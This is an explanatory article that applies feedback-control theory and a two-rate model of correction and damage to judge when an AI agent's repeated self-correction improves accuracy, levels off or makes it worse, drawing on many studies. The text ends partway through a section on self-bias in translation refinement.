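# When Repeated Self-Correction by AI Agents Converges and When It Diverges

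## Self-correction loops and the basics of feedback control

In a self-correction loop, an AI system produces an output, checks it, revises it and repeats. AI agents depend heavily on such loops. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. Some loops improve the work, while others settle on a mistake, alternate between answers or spoil something that was correct. Feedback control is the branch of engineering that deals with machines that measure an error and act to reduce it. It has terms for these differences, and several research groups applied it to language models in 2026.

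The repair loop in *ExecCritic* (2026), a system that uses tests to improve coding agents, is a simple example. It begins when the agent's patch, a set of changes to source code, fails a test. The agent cannot open the test file, but it receives the output of the failed run, edits the source code and runs the test again. The loop ends when the patch passes. If the fifth revision still fails, the surrounding program submits the latest version anyway. The agent's instructions warn that the test may be incomplete or wrong, so a failure is evidence of a fault in the patch but not proof of one.

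A round is one pass of checking and revising. The checker is whatever judges the output, which here is the test. Many papers call it the "verifier". The reviser is the model that rewrites the output.

Agents do not always respond to a failed test with another round of correction. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) measured how often two coding models followed a failed test with another edit and another test run. The rates were 77% and 78% initially and rose to 86% and 87% after training on tasks whose requirements constrain one another. Agents also edit without checking at all. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a method for collecting training examples from coding agents, includes a rule for detecting when an agent has edited Rust code and goes on reading files without validating the change, which leaves it with no measurement by which to correct itself.

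### Retry, repair, refinement and reflection

Several procedures are called self-correction, and they differ mainly in what each attempt receives from the one before. In plain retry, the program discards the failed attempt and starts the task again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used plain retry as a baseline on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The program reset the household and began a new trial whenever the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. Even plain retry therefore needs a checker to decide that an attempt has failed; here, the checker was a crude rule. Independent resampling is similar. It uses a budget for fresh attempts that receive nothing from earlier ones, and a more elaborate loop is justified only if it performs better.

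Repair from feedback keeps the failed attempt and adds information about what is wrong with it, as in the *ExecCritic* loop. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is an early general version. Its model writes an answer, looks for evidence with a search engine or runs the code in an interpreter, writes a critique based on the results, and revises. On factual questions, *CRITIC* allowed up to three corrections and stopped early if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. The evidence comes from outside the model, but the model interprets it, so the check is only partly external.

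In self-refinement, a model revises its output using only its own judgment, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) prompted one model to write a draft, give feedback on it, and then rewrite it, for up to four rounds. In one example, the draft is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model's feedback identifies this as slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewritten function uses. Whether a loop is intrinsic matters in practice. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available.

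*Reflexion* uses reflection with memory, in which a model writes a short account of what went wrong after a failed trial and stores it. The next trial starts from the beginning, as in plain retry, but with up to three of these notes in the prompt. On AlfWorld, the agent with notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, whereas plain retry stopped improving between the sixth and seventh. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the baselines without notes never solved a question on a later trial after failing it on the first. This is good evidence that the notes helped in a way that repetition alone did not, at least for the models of 2023. Between HotPotQA trials, however, the program compared each answer with the answer key and told the agent whether it was right, an advantage that a deployed agent would lack.

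These procedures overlap. Madaan and colleagues, for instance, appended all earlier drafts and feedback to the prompt, so their self-refinement also has a memory.

### The parts of a feedback loop

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) divides the loop into a language model that produces the output, a critic model that gives feedback and a refine model that makes the repair, and compares them to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. Control engineering divides the loop more finely. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) defines a closed loop as one in which the controller generates its input by comparing the state of a process with an expected state. In the standard example of a heated room, the target is the chosen temperature, the sensor is a thermometer, and the controller is the thermostat, which sets how much heat to supply. The actuator,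 the part that acts on the world, is the heater, and the plant, the thing it acts on, is the room.

| Part | Heated room | Coding agent with tests | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chosen temperature | Behavior that the task asks for | Quality that the prompt describes |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Test suite | The model, writing feedback |
| Controller | Thermostat | The model, choosing a change | The same model, whose feedback proposes a change |
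| Actuator | Heater | File editor | The same model, rewriting the draft |
| Plant | Room | Codebase | The draft |

Self-refinement is unusual because, as the last column shows, one model acts as sensor, controller and actuator, and it also wrote the first draft. An engineer who distrusts a thermometer can check it against a second one. In self-refinement, the same model does the work and checks it, so a misunderstanding that causes an error can also make the model's check miss it.

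Researchers disagree about the language model's role in the control loop. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) treats the model as the plant, with a repair prompt as the control input. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) calls the model "both controller and plant". In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the controller is the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, passes on its tool calls and determines when to stop. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives the agent's memory and the delay of its tools separate variables, because both change how the whole system behaves over time.

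Engineers draw the boundary of a plant to suit the problem, so all of these choices are valid. But the differences make the papers hard to compare, because a "controller failure" is a failure of the harness in one paper and may be a failure of the model in another. Treating the work itself as the plant, as in the table, has a practical advantage because the error is then a property of something people can inspect.

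The first two rows also differ in a way the table doesn't show. A thermometer measures the same quantity the user set a target for, but a test suite checks only some of the behavior the task requires, and the loop can reduce only the errors that the tests detect.

### Loop gain

The simplest feedback loop has one number for its error. Call the error in round t eₜ, and suppose that the controller measures it exactly and applies a correction of k times that error in the opposite direction. What remains is

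eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·eₜ = (1 − k)·eₜ

The number k is the loop gain, the size of the correction relative to the error that prompted it. Starting from an error of 8, three values of k give three different sequences of errors.

| Loop gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| k = 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| k = 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

With k = 0.5, each correction removes half of the error. With k = 1.5, each correction goes past the target, which engineers call overshoot, but the error still shrinks. With k = 2.5, each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, so the next correction is larger and the error grows.

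After t rounds, the error is (1 − k)ᵗ times the original. It dies away only if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 0 and 2. In systems with many interacting quantities, a matrix replaces 1 − k. MIT's *Matrix PID* (2025), a lecture on control design, gives the equivalent condition that every eigenvalue of the matrix (roughly, its growth factor along each independent direction) must be smaller than 1 in magnitude.

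At k = 1, a single round removes the whole error. At k = 0, the error never changes, and at k = 2 it alternates between 8 and −8 forever. A negative k makes each correction point in the wrong direction, so the error grows without changing sign. In the runaway case of k = 2.5, every correction points in the right direction but is so large that the error still grows. A reviser can therefore make the error worse even when the feedback is accurate and the reviser follows its direction.

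A few language tasks fit this equation closely. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise a text to an exact word count and told them after each draft how many words to add or remove. The error is the current word count minus the target, so the next error is exactly the current error plus the change in length. If a model is 8 words over and deletes 4, its gain in that round is 0.5. If it deletes 20 instead, its gain is 2.5 and the text ends up 12 words short.

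### Four outcomes

Ideally, the loop settles on a right answer. The error reaches zero, or comes close enough, and the output becomes a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged.

A loop can also settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the word counter in the previous example always reads 3 words too low. With k = 0.5 and a true error of 8, the reviser responds to a measured error of 5, and the true error falls to 5.5, then to 4.25, and eventually to 3, where the measured error is zero and the corrections stop. Any other gain between 0 and 2 leads to the same final error, so tuning the reviser does not remove it.

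*When Requirements Interact* documents a case of this outcome in real code. An agent running the model Qwen3.8-Max had to repair the code that collects transaction signatures in Hyperledger Iroha, a blockchain platform. One requirement was that adding a signature to one copy of the pending records must not alter any other copy. The agent wrote a test for this, changed the code and ran three test suites three times, and all 39 tests passed in every run. A separate verifier then copied a complete set of records, added a signature to the copy and found two signatures in the original where there should have been one. The agent's test had covered transactions imported into an empty destination but not this kind of copying, so rerunning the suites could not reveal the fault.

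A text can stop changing without being good. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly refine the abstracts of machine-learning papers. The distance between successive drafts shrank exponentially, much like the errors in the first row of the gain table. The study interprets the end point as a text that the model prefers, but a reader might prefer an earlier draft.

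The third outcome is oscillation, which can mean that errors alternate in sign or that the agent alternates between the same outputs. Errors that alternate in sign may still be shrinking, as with k = 1.5, so a sign change alone is not a reason to stop. An agent that returns to an answer it has already rejected is more worrying. Wu and colleagues detect this by comparing each answer with the one two rounds earlier.

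Growing error is the fourth outcome, and the only one that counts as divergence in the strict sense. It requires an error with a size, such as an error in word count. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, cannot diverge in this sense because it always lies between 0 and 100%. When Wu and colleagues report "instability" because accuracy fell under a generic request to reconsider, they mean divergence in the looser sense that a loop's results get worse with iteration. A single answer that can only be right or wrong has no loop gain. Accuracy over a large set of such answers may fall from round to round, but it cannot fall forever, so researchers need to find out how fast it falls and where it levels off.

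Whether a loop settles is also separate from whether the program stops. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one case, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested another web search, and added each exchange to the prompt. A cap on the number of rounds, like the five revisions in *ExecCritic*, prevents endless looping but does not improve what the loop has produced by then.

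### Limits of the analogy

Language models differ from the one-number loop in several ways. One is that they are random, so the same draft and feedback can lead to different revisions. The abstracts in the GPT-5.5 experiment kept fluctuating slightly under the default sampling settings, and reached exact fixed points sooner when the researchers turned sampling off. A theory of such loops can therefore describe only averages or probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call an agent's run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases. This is a weak property, because even an agent that stays at the same wrong answer forever has it.

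Models are also nonlinear because the gain depends on the size and direction of the request. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when told to shorten a text and add too few when told to lengthen it. No single k describes such a model, and a loop may be stable for small errors but unstable for large ones.

The most serious difficulty is that most tasks have no single scale of error. Zhang and colleagues leave the distance in their definition to be chosen for each task, and for code the right choice is far from obvious. A program that fails two tests may need one changed character or a new design. In the Iroha case, the edit that satisfied the requirement to combine signatures also violated the requirement to keep the copies separate, so it moved the work both toward the target and away from it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of systems that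 combine language models with conventional controllers, such as robots and vehicles, found that even there researchers have mostly not analyzed how stability changes when the model switches the controller from one mode to another. The range from 0 to 2 is exact for the equation above, but for an agent it is better understood as a reason to measure how strongly the reviser reacts than as a guarantee of convergence.

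Some ideas from control theory need neither a constant gain nor a single scale, so they transfer more easily. Sensor bias is a systematic error in the check that repeating the check does not average away. A model that overrates its own writing is a biased sensor. Integrator windup can affect a controller that keeps a running sum of past errors. The sum builds up while corrections have no effect, then distorts later corrections. Observability is whether someone can infer a system's true state from its measured outputs, for example whether a program is correct from the tests it has passed.

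## How fixing and breaking rates determine accuracy over repeated rounds

When each answer is either right or wrong, two rates can describe how accuracy over many answers changes from round to round. The correction rate, c, is the probability that a round turns a wrong answer right. The damage rate, d, is the probability that a round turns a right answer wrong. If both rates stay constant, they determine where accuracy levels off, how quickly it gets there and whether another round helps.

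### The two-rate model

Let aₜ be the accuracy after t rounds. A right answer stays right with probability 1 − d, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability c. Adding the two groups gives the next accuracy:

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)·aₜ + c·(1 − aₜ)

Suppose each round fixes 20% of the wrong answers (c = 0.20) and breaks 5% of the right ones (d = 0.05), and a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. The first round fixes 80 of the 400 wrong answers and breaks 30 of the 600 right ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. The next round raises it to 68.75%.

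Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes, which means that c·(1 − a) = d·a. Solving for a gives the fixed point:

a* = c/(c + d)

In the example, this is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy approaches it:

aₜ₊₁ − a* = (1 − c − d)·(aₜ − a*)

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and the fixed point a* by 1 − c − d, which is 0.75 here. This equation has the same form as the one for loop gain, with c + d in place of k. But while an accurate controller drives its error toward zero, this loop moves accuracy toward a*, which may be far below 100%.

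Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy reaches the fixed point. In the example, when 800 of 1,000 answers are right, each round breaks 40 right answers and fixes 40 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 80%.

Several papers use this model under different names. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a confidence level (CL), the probability that a right answer survives a round, and a critique score (CS), the correction rate. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then derived the equation for repeated rounds. Liu and Meng derived the condition under which a round helps, and Reitich (2026) derived it independently in *Correction and Corruption*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied both rates in 29 models with downloadable weights.

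| Quantity | Symbol here | Yang and colleagues | Liu and Meng | Reitich | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | c | CS | ECR | c | RecoveryRate |
| Damage rate | d | 1 − CL | EIR | γ | HarmRate |
| Fixed point | c/(c + d) | Upp | – | – | – |
| Per-round factor | 1 − c − d | α | – | – | – |

The first equation holds exactly, by definition, for a round that has already happened. It makes a testable prediction only if the same c and d are assumed to apply to later rounds or other questions. The two rates also combine the effects of the checker and the reviser, which a model with four parameters can separate.

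### Why the same loop helps on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones

A round raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. That requires c·(1 − a) > d·a, or

c/d > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If d is above zero, the condition holds exactly when accuracy is below the fixed point.

If the model in the example starts at 90% accuracy instead of 60%, one round fixes 20 of its 100 wrong answers but breaks 45 of its 900 right ones. Accuracy falls to 87.5%, then to 85.6% after a second round. The fixing and breaking rates haven't changed, but on an easy task the model has many right answers to break and few wrong ones to fix. Reitich points out that the required ratio of fixing rate to breaking rate rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a breaking rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the model fixes every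 mistake.

In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one round of self-correction raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo was less likely to break a right answer, with a damage rate of 3.2% against 8.3% for Llama3-8B. It still lost accuracy because it started above its fixed point of 88%, while Llama3-8B started below its fixed point of 84%.

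A model can fix many of its wrong answers and still lose accuracy if it breaks too many of its right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Zhang found that Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers but broke 5.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Olmo-3.1-32B fixed only 20.7% of its wrong answers, but its accuracy rose by 1.7 points because it broke only 1.4% of its right ones.

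A second possible disadvantage of stronger models is that their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Rechecking can often fix an arithmetic slip, but it may not fix a misunderstanding of the problem. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68%, while DeepSeek's leveled off at 20% after the first round. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of so few models cannot establish a general rule.

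Comparing accuracy before and after a round gives only the difference between the number of fixes and the number of breaks. Reitich illustrates this with an earlier result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. The model may have broken 8 answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 of its mistakes. Estimating c and d requires a record of each answer before and after the round.

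### Why accuracy cannot diverge

Because c and d are probabilities, their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the per-round factor 1 − c − d lies between −1 and 1. Accuracy therefore never moves further from the fixed point. When a loop with constant rates lowers accuracy, the losses shrink over the rounds and accuracy levels off.

Accuracy does not move toward a single fixed point in two extreme cases. If the fixing and breaking rates are both 0, accuracy stays where it started. If both are 1, every answer switches between right and wrong in every round, so 70% accuracy becomes 30%, then 70% again. Between these extremes, if the two rates add up to more than 1, accuracy alternates above and below the fixed point as it gets closer to it.

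Prompts can move a real model across that range. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of asking Llama3-8B to reconsider its answers: repeating the question, encouraging confidence in the answer, and encouraging criticism of it. The BoolQ rates imply these fixed points:

| Prompt | c | d | c + d | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 0.298 | 0.140 | 0.438 | 68% |
| Encourage confidence | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.128 | 70% |
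| Encourage criticism | 0.623 | 0.454 | 1.077 | 58% |

The critical prompt doubled the correction rate but more than tripled the damage rate. It would bring accuracy almost to its final level in one round, but that level is the lowest of the three prompts. The confidence prompt has the highest final level but would take many rounds to approach it. A high correction rate can therefore mean only that the model changes its answers easily, especially on yes-or-no questions, where any change to a wrong answer makes it right.

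In their 2025 theory, Yang and colleagues assume that the per-round factor is between 0 and 1, but with the critical prompt it is about −0.08. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the prompt, although the predicted overshoot here is tiny.

### What happens when nothing breaks

If d = 0 and c is above zero, the fixed point is 100%. The share of wrong answers shrinks by a factor of 1 − c in each round:

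aₜ = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ·(1 − a₀)

If a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers in each round (c = 0.20) and never breaks a right one, its accuracy rises from 60% to about 96% after ten rounds. A model with a lower but nonzero fixing rate also reaches 96%, but it needs more rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested this case with an oracle, a checker that never misjudges an answer. On tasks that required a written answer, the program stopped revising as soon as the model produced a correct one. Accuracy rose quickly toward 100% and passed the limit that the same model approached without the oracle. This result reflects the value of knowing when to stop as much as the model's ability to correct itself, since repeated guessing would also reach the right answer eventually.

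*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that correction rates varied widely among five models that were told truthfully whether each answer was right, but not why. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. A random reshuffle would have fixed 33.3%, so Mistral and Llama did much worse than chance, apparently because they held on to their first ideas.

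If Llama corrected 16.8% of its remaining wrong answers every round and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, 25 rounds would remove about 99% of its errors. But 16.8% is an average across questions. If a model keeps returning to the same wrong answer on some questions, its correction rate on those is zero, and its accuracy levels off below 100% however good the checker is.

### Predicting five rounds from one

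The 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues is the most direct test of the model over several rounds. It covers eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets that range from mathematics and programming to general knowledge, but only some of the 64 combinations. The researchers repeated each question to make the language model reconsider, sampled five responses per question and tracked accuracy over five rounds.

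The researchers estimated the starting accuracy and the rates c and d from a single round, calculated the rest of the curve, and plotted it against the measured accuracy. The curves matched closely across the datasets. For Llama3-8B, both rates also stayed nearly constant from round to round. They judged the fit by eye, so the result supports the model's general shape more than any exact forecast.

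The model also explains why Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from round to round and then leveled off when the prompt was "Are you sure?" The question led Llama3-8B to change correct answers to wrong ones, which put the fixed point below the starting accuracy.

In another test, the researchers set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% by choosing which initial answers the model received. Accuracy converged to the same level each time, as the theory predicts. However, this does not show that one pair of rates fits every question. If each question has its own constant rates, with c + d between 0 and 2, its probability of a right answer approaches its own fixed point from any start. The average over the dataset then also converges to the same level from any start, even when the pooled rates give the wrong value for that level.

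### The damage-rate threshold

Liu and Meng used the inequality to ask which models should revise their answers. They tested seven models on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. Models with damage rates above about 0.5% lost accuracy. Of those below that rate, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 lost accuracy, so a stronger model does not necessarily revise more safely. An earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), reports a damage rate of about 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

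The inequality explains why the threshold was so low. A round raises accuracy only if the damage rate d is below c·(1 − a)/a, where c is the correction rate and a is the current accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy and a correction rate of 10%, that limit is 0.53%. At 60% accuracy and the same correction rate, the limit is 6.7%. The 0.5% threshold is therefore specific to the models and tasks in the experiment.

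Zhang found an extreme counterexample on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B broke 19.1% of its right answers and still gained 25.5 points. It started with only 230 right answers out of 1,319 and fixed 381 wrong ones, so it would have improved even if it had broken all 230. But the starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on GSM8K in the 2024 experiments. Zhang counted missing answers as wrong, so some corrections may have supplied a readable answer where the first response had none, without changing the reasoning.

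Liu and Meng's most useful experiment changed the damage rate directly, using a verify-first prompt that has the model check its answer before revising it. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompt reduced the damage rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. It made almost no difference to models whose damage rate was already below the threshold. The experiment provides stronger evidence than a comparison between models because only the instructions changed.

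Small damage rates accumulate over repeated rounds. A constant damage rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss of 6.2 points would take at least four rounds at that rate. A one-round test could easily miss such a problem.

The remedy replaced the loss with only a small gain, because preventing damage preserves right answers but doesn't fix wrong ones. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent degradation, but real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably requires training. They also tried adaptive self-consistency, which stopped the harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

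### Measurements on newer models

Some models tested later break far more than 0.5% of their right answers and still improve. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several tasks without outside feedback. The paper reports fixes and breaks as shares of all questions, so the rates below were calculated by dividing fixes by the share of answers that were initially wrong, and breaks by the share that were initially right. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and the SAT problems require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

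*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, compares the first answer Qwen 3.8 Max seriously considers with its final answer. The model corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones. These revisions happened within one stretch of reasoning, not in separate rounds.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | c | d | Accuracy after | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
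| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 85.1% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT problems | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, picture puzzles | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% | 79% |

The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that the rates depend on the task as well as the model. On SAT problems, where the model can check its proposed values by substituting them into the formula, it broke no right answers. On BBEH, it broke more than a third of its right answers. Its accuracy there barely moved because it started near its fixed point, even though 26% of all its answers switched between right and wrong. Neither of the small BBEH changes in the table was statistically significant.

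Related models can also differ considerably in how many errors they fix and introduce. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models whether to keep or abandon recommendations based on an inaccurate simulator, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had initially abandoned. Newer models still make both kinds of change, so corrections and new errors still need to be counted separately.

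### Mixed difficulty and misleading forecasts

The two-rate model treats all wrong answers as equally easy to fix. In practice, the first round fixes many of the easy errors, so the remaining errors are harder on average. The pooled correction rate then falls even if neither the agent nor the individual questions have changed.

This can make a forecast badly misleading. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, half have a correction rate of 38% and half have a correction rate of 2%. The damage rate is 5% for all of them, and the model initially answers 60% of each half correctly. In the first round, it fixes 76 of the 200 wrong answers in the easier half and 4 of 200 in the harder half. The pooled rates are c = 0.20 and d = 0.05, as in the earlier example, so a forecast based on that round predicts that accuracy will climb toward 80%.

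| Round | Forecast from round 1 | Actual accuracy | Pooled c in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | – |
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 67.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 68.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 68.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 66.0% | – |
| Limit | 80.0% | 58.5% | – |

Actual accuracy peaks in the fourth round and then declines, eventually to less than the 60% it started from. Accuracy on the easier half of the questions rises quickly and levels off at 88%. On the harder half, the agent slowly loses right answers and almost never recovers them, so accuracy falls toward 29%. Repeated self-correction can therefore raise overall accuracy at first and lower it later, even though each question's fixing and breaking rates stay constant. If all questions shared one pair of constant rates, accuracy could never rise for several rounds and then fall.

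Selection also affects right answers. If some are much more fragile than others, the fragile ones break first, so the pooled damage rate falls and a forecast from the first round is too pessimistic. Whether the overall forecast is too high or too low depends on whether right answers differ more in fragility or wrong answers differ more in how hard they are to fix.

Some measured curves look more like the mixed example than the simple model. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) ran up to three correction rounds on six benchmarks and found that the first round produced most of the improvement. When each revision replaced the previous one, Qwen3-4B kept improving, while Qwen3-8B peaked in the second round and declined in the third by an amount small enough that chance could explain it.

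In *TableSeek* (2026), a system that searches collections of tables for evidence raised its hit rate with the model GLM-Z1 from 0.062 to 0.206 in the first round, but only to 0.225 by the eighth. Constant fixing and breaking rates could produce a similar curve only if the system lost about two-thirds of its successful results in every round and replaced them with new ones. *TableSeek* gives a simpler explanation, that the first round fixed most of the errors the model could fix.

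Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern in the same experiment. Its hit rate rose from 0.201 to 0.301 and then 0.330. Constant fixing and breaking rates would imply a limit of about 0.34, but the hit rate reached 0.392 in the seventh round. A mixture of easier and harder errors would produce a few quick gains followed by many slow ones, though hit rates alone cannot rule out other causes.

Reitich tested the effect of difficulty more directly, using arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations. Mistral first solved each problem alone, then solved it again with a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Although this was help from another model rather than self-correction, the same fixing and breaking rates apply. Rates pooled across levels predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the new problems all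 came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

In ordinary tasks, nobody labels the questions by difficulty. Reitich tried to predict the rates for GSM8K problems from visible features such as length and number of sentences, with little success. A developer may know that a pooled rate hides important differences between questions but be unable to tell which questions are hard.

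### How prompts and history change the rates

Even on the same questions, the rates depend on the instructions. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial BoolQ answers with five different requests to reconsider. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least with neutral wording. More forceful requests to change the answer added more breaks than fixes. Editing the prompt therefore makes existing estimates of c and d unreliable.

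Adding material to the prompt can also greatly affect how often a model breaks working programs. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. The experiment included no failing programs, so it cannot show whether the extra material would have helped Llama fix enough of them to compensate.

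The format of the answer also matters. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers improved quickly in the first one or two rounds but could later drift away from a correct answer. On a multiple-choice test about ambiguous pronouns, the models changed few answers, so they kept most of their right ones and rarely corrected a wrong one.

A more basic problem is that the equation assumes the next round depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how the model arrived at it. Yang and colleagues tried to satisfy this assumption by giving the model only its latest answer in each round, and the loop in *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* does the same. This removes earlier attempts from the model's input, but the model may still correct one wrong answer to a question easily and repeatedly keep another. A wrong answer that has survived three checks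 is more likely to be one the model keeps.

Reitich tested this assumption with a chain of two steps. Mistral revised its answer after reading a solution by Llama 3.2, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. If only the correctness of the intermediate answer mattered, the rates for the two steps would combine to give the rates for the whole chain. The combined rates differed from the actual ones by about 2 to 6 percentage points on average within each set of problems, but the largest difference in any group was 13 points. When Reitich used pooled rates from earlier problems to predict the final accuracy on new ones, the predictions were off by 12 points for pairs of linear equations and 11 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points.

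Many agents keep their earlier drafts, error messages and notes in the prompt, so their history can influence the next revision even more directly than in these experiments. Such an agent's first-round rates reflect a short prompt with no failed attempts in it, but by the fifth round the prompt is long and includes failed attempts.

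## When a model judges its own work

The fixing and breaking rates show how a round changes a set of answers, but not why. One possible cause in intrinsic self-correction is sensor bias, because the same model revises and judges the answer.

### What a biased sensor does to a loop

The word counter that always read 3 words too low is one case of a general rule. If a check reads the true error eₜ too low by a fixed amount b, the controller corrects k times the measured error, eₜ − b:

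eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·(eₜ − b) = (1 − k)·eₜ + k·b

With k = 0.5, b = 2 and a starting error of 10, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting b from both sides of the equation gives eₜ₊₁ − b = (1 − k)·(eₜ − b), so the measured error shrinks by the same factor as in a loop with a perfect sensor. With a stable gain, the true error settles at b. Someone who sees only the readings 8, 4, 2 and 1 cannot tell this loop from an accurate one that started with a true error of 8.

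Averaging repeated checks reduces random error but not bias. If single readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4, the average of 16 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1. If a bias also lowers every reading by 2, it lowers the average by 2. Similarly, asking a model 16 times whether its answer is right can smooth out inconsistent verdicts, but not a misunderstanding that affects all 16.

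The bias b may also grow. If it rises by g in every round, the measured error settles at −g/k, while the true error eventually rises by g per round. With k = 0.5 and g = 1, the measured error stays near −2 as the true error grows without limit. The process then diverges in the strict sense, even though the reviser's gain k is well within the stable range.

### How self-bias grows during refinement

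Translation is a good test for such a bias because reviewers can score errors on a scale. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA2-7B, translate 100 passages each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model then spent ten rounds listing the errors in its translation, rewriting it and scoring the result. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error took off 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before.

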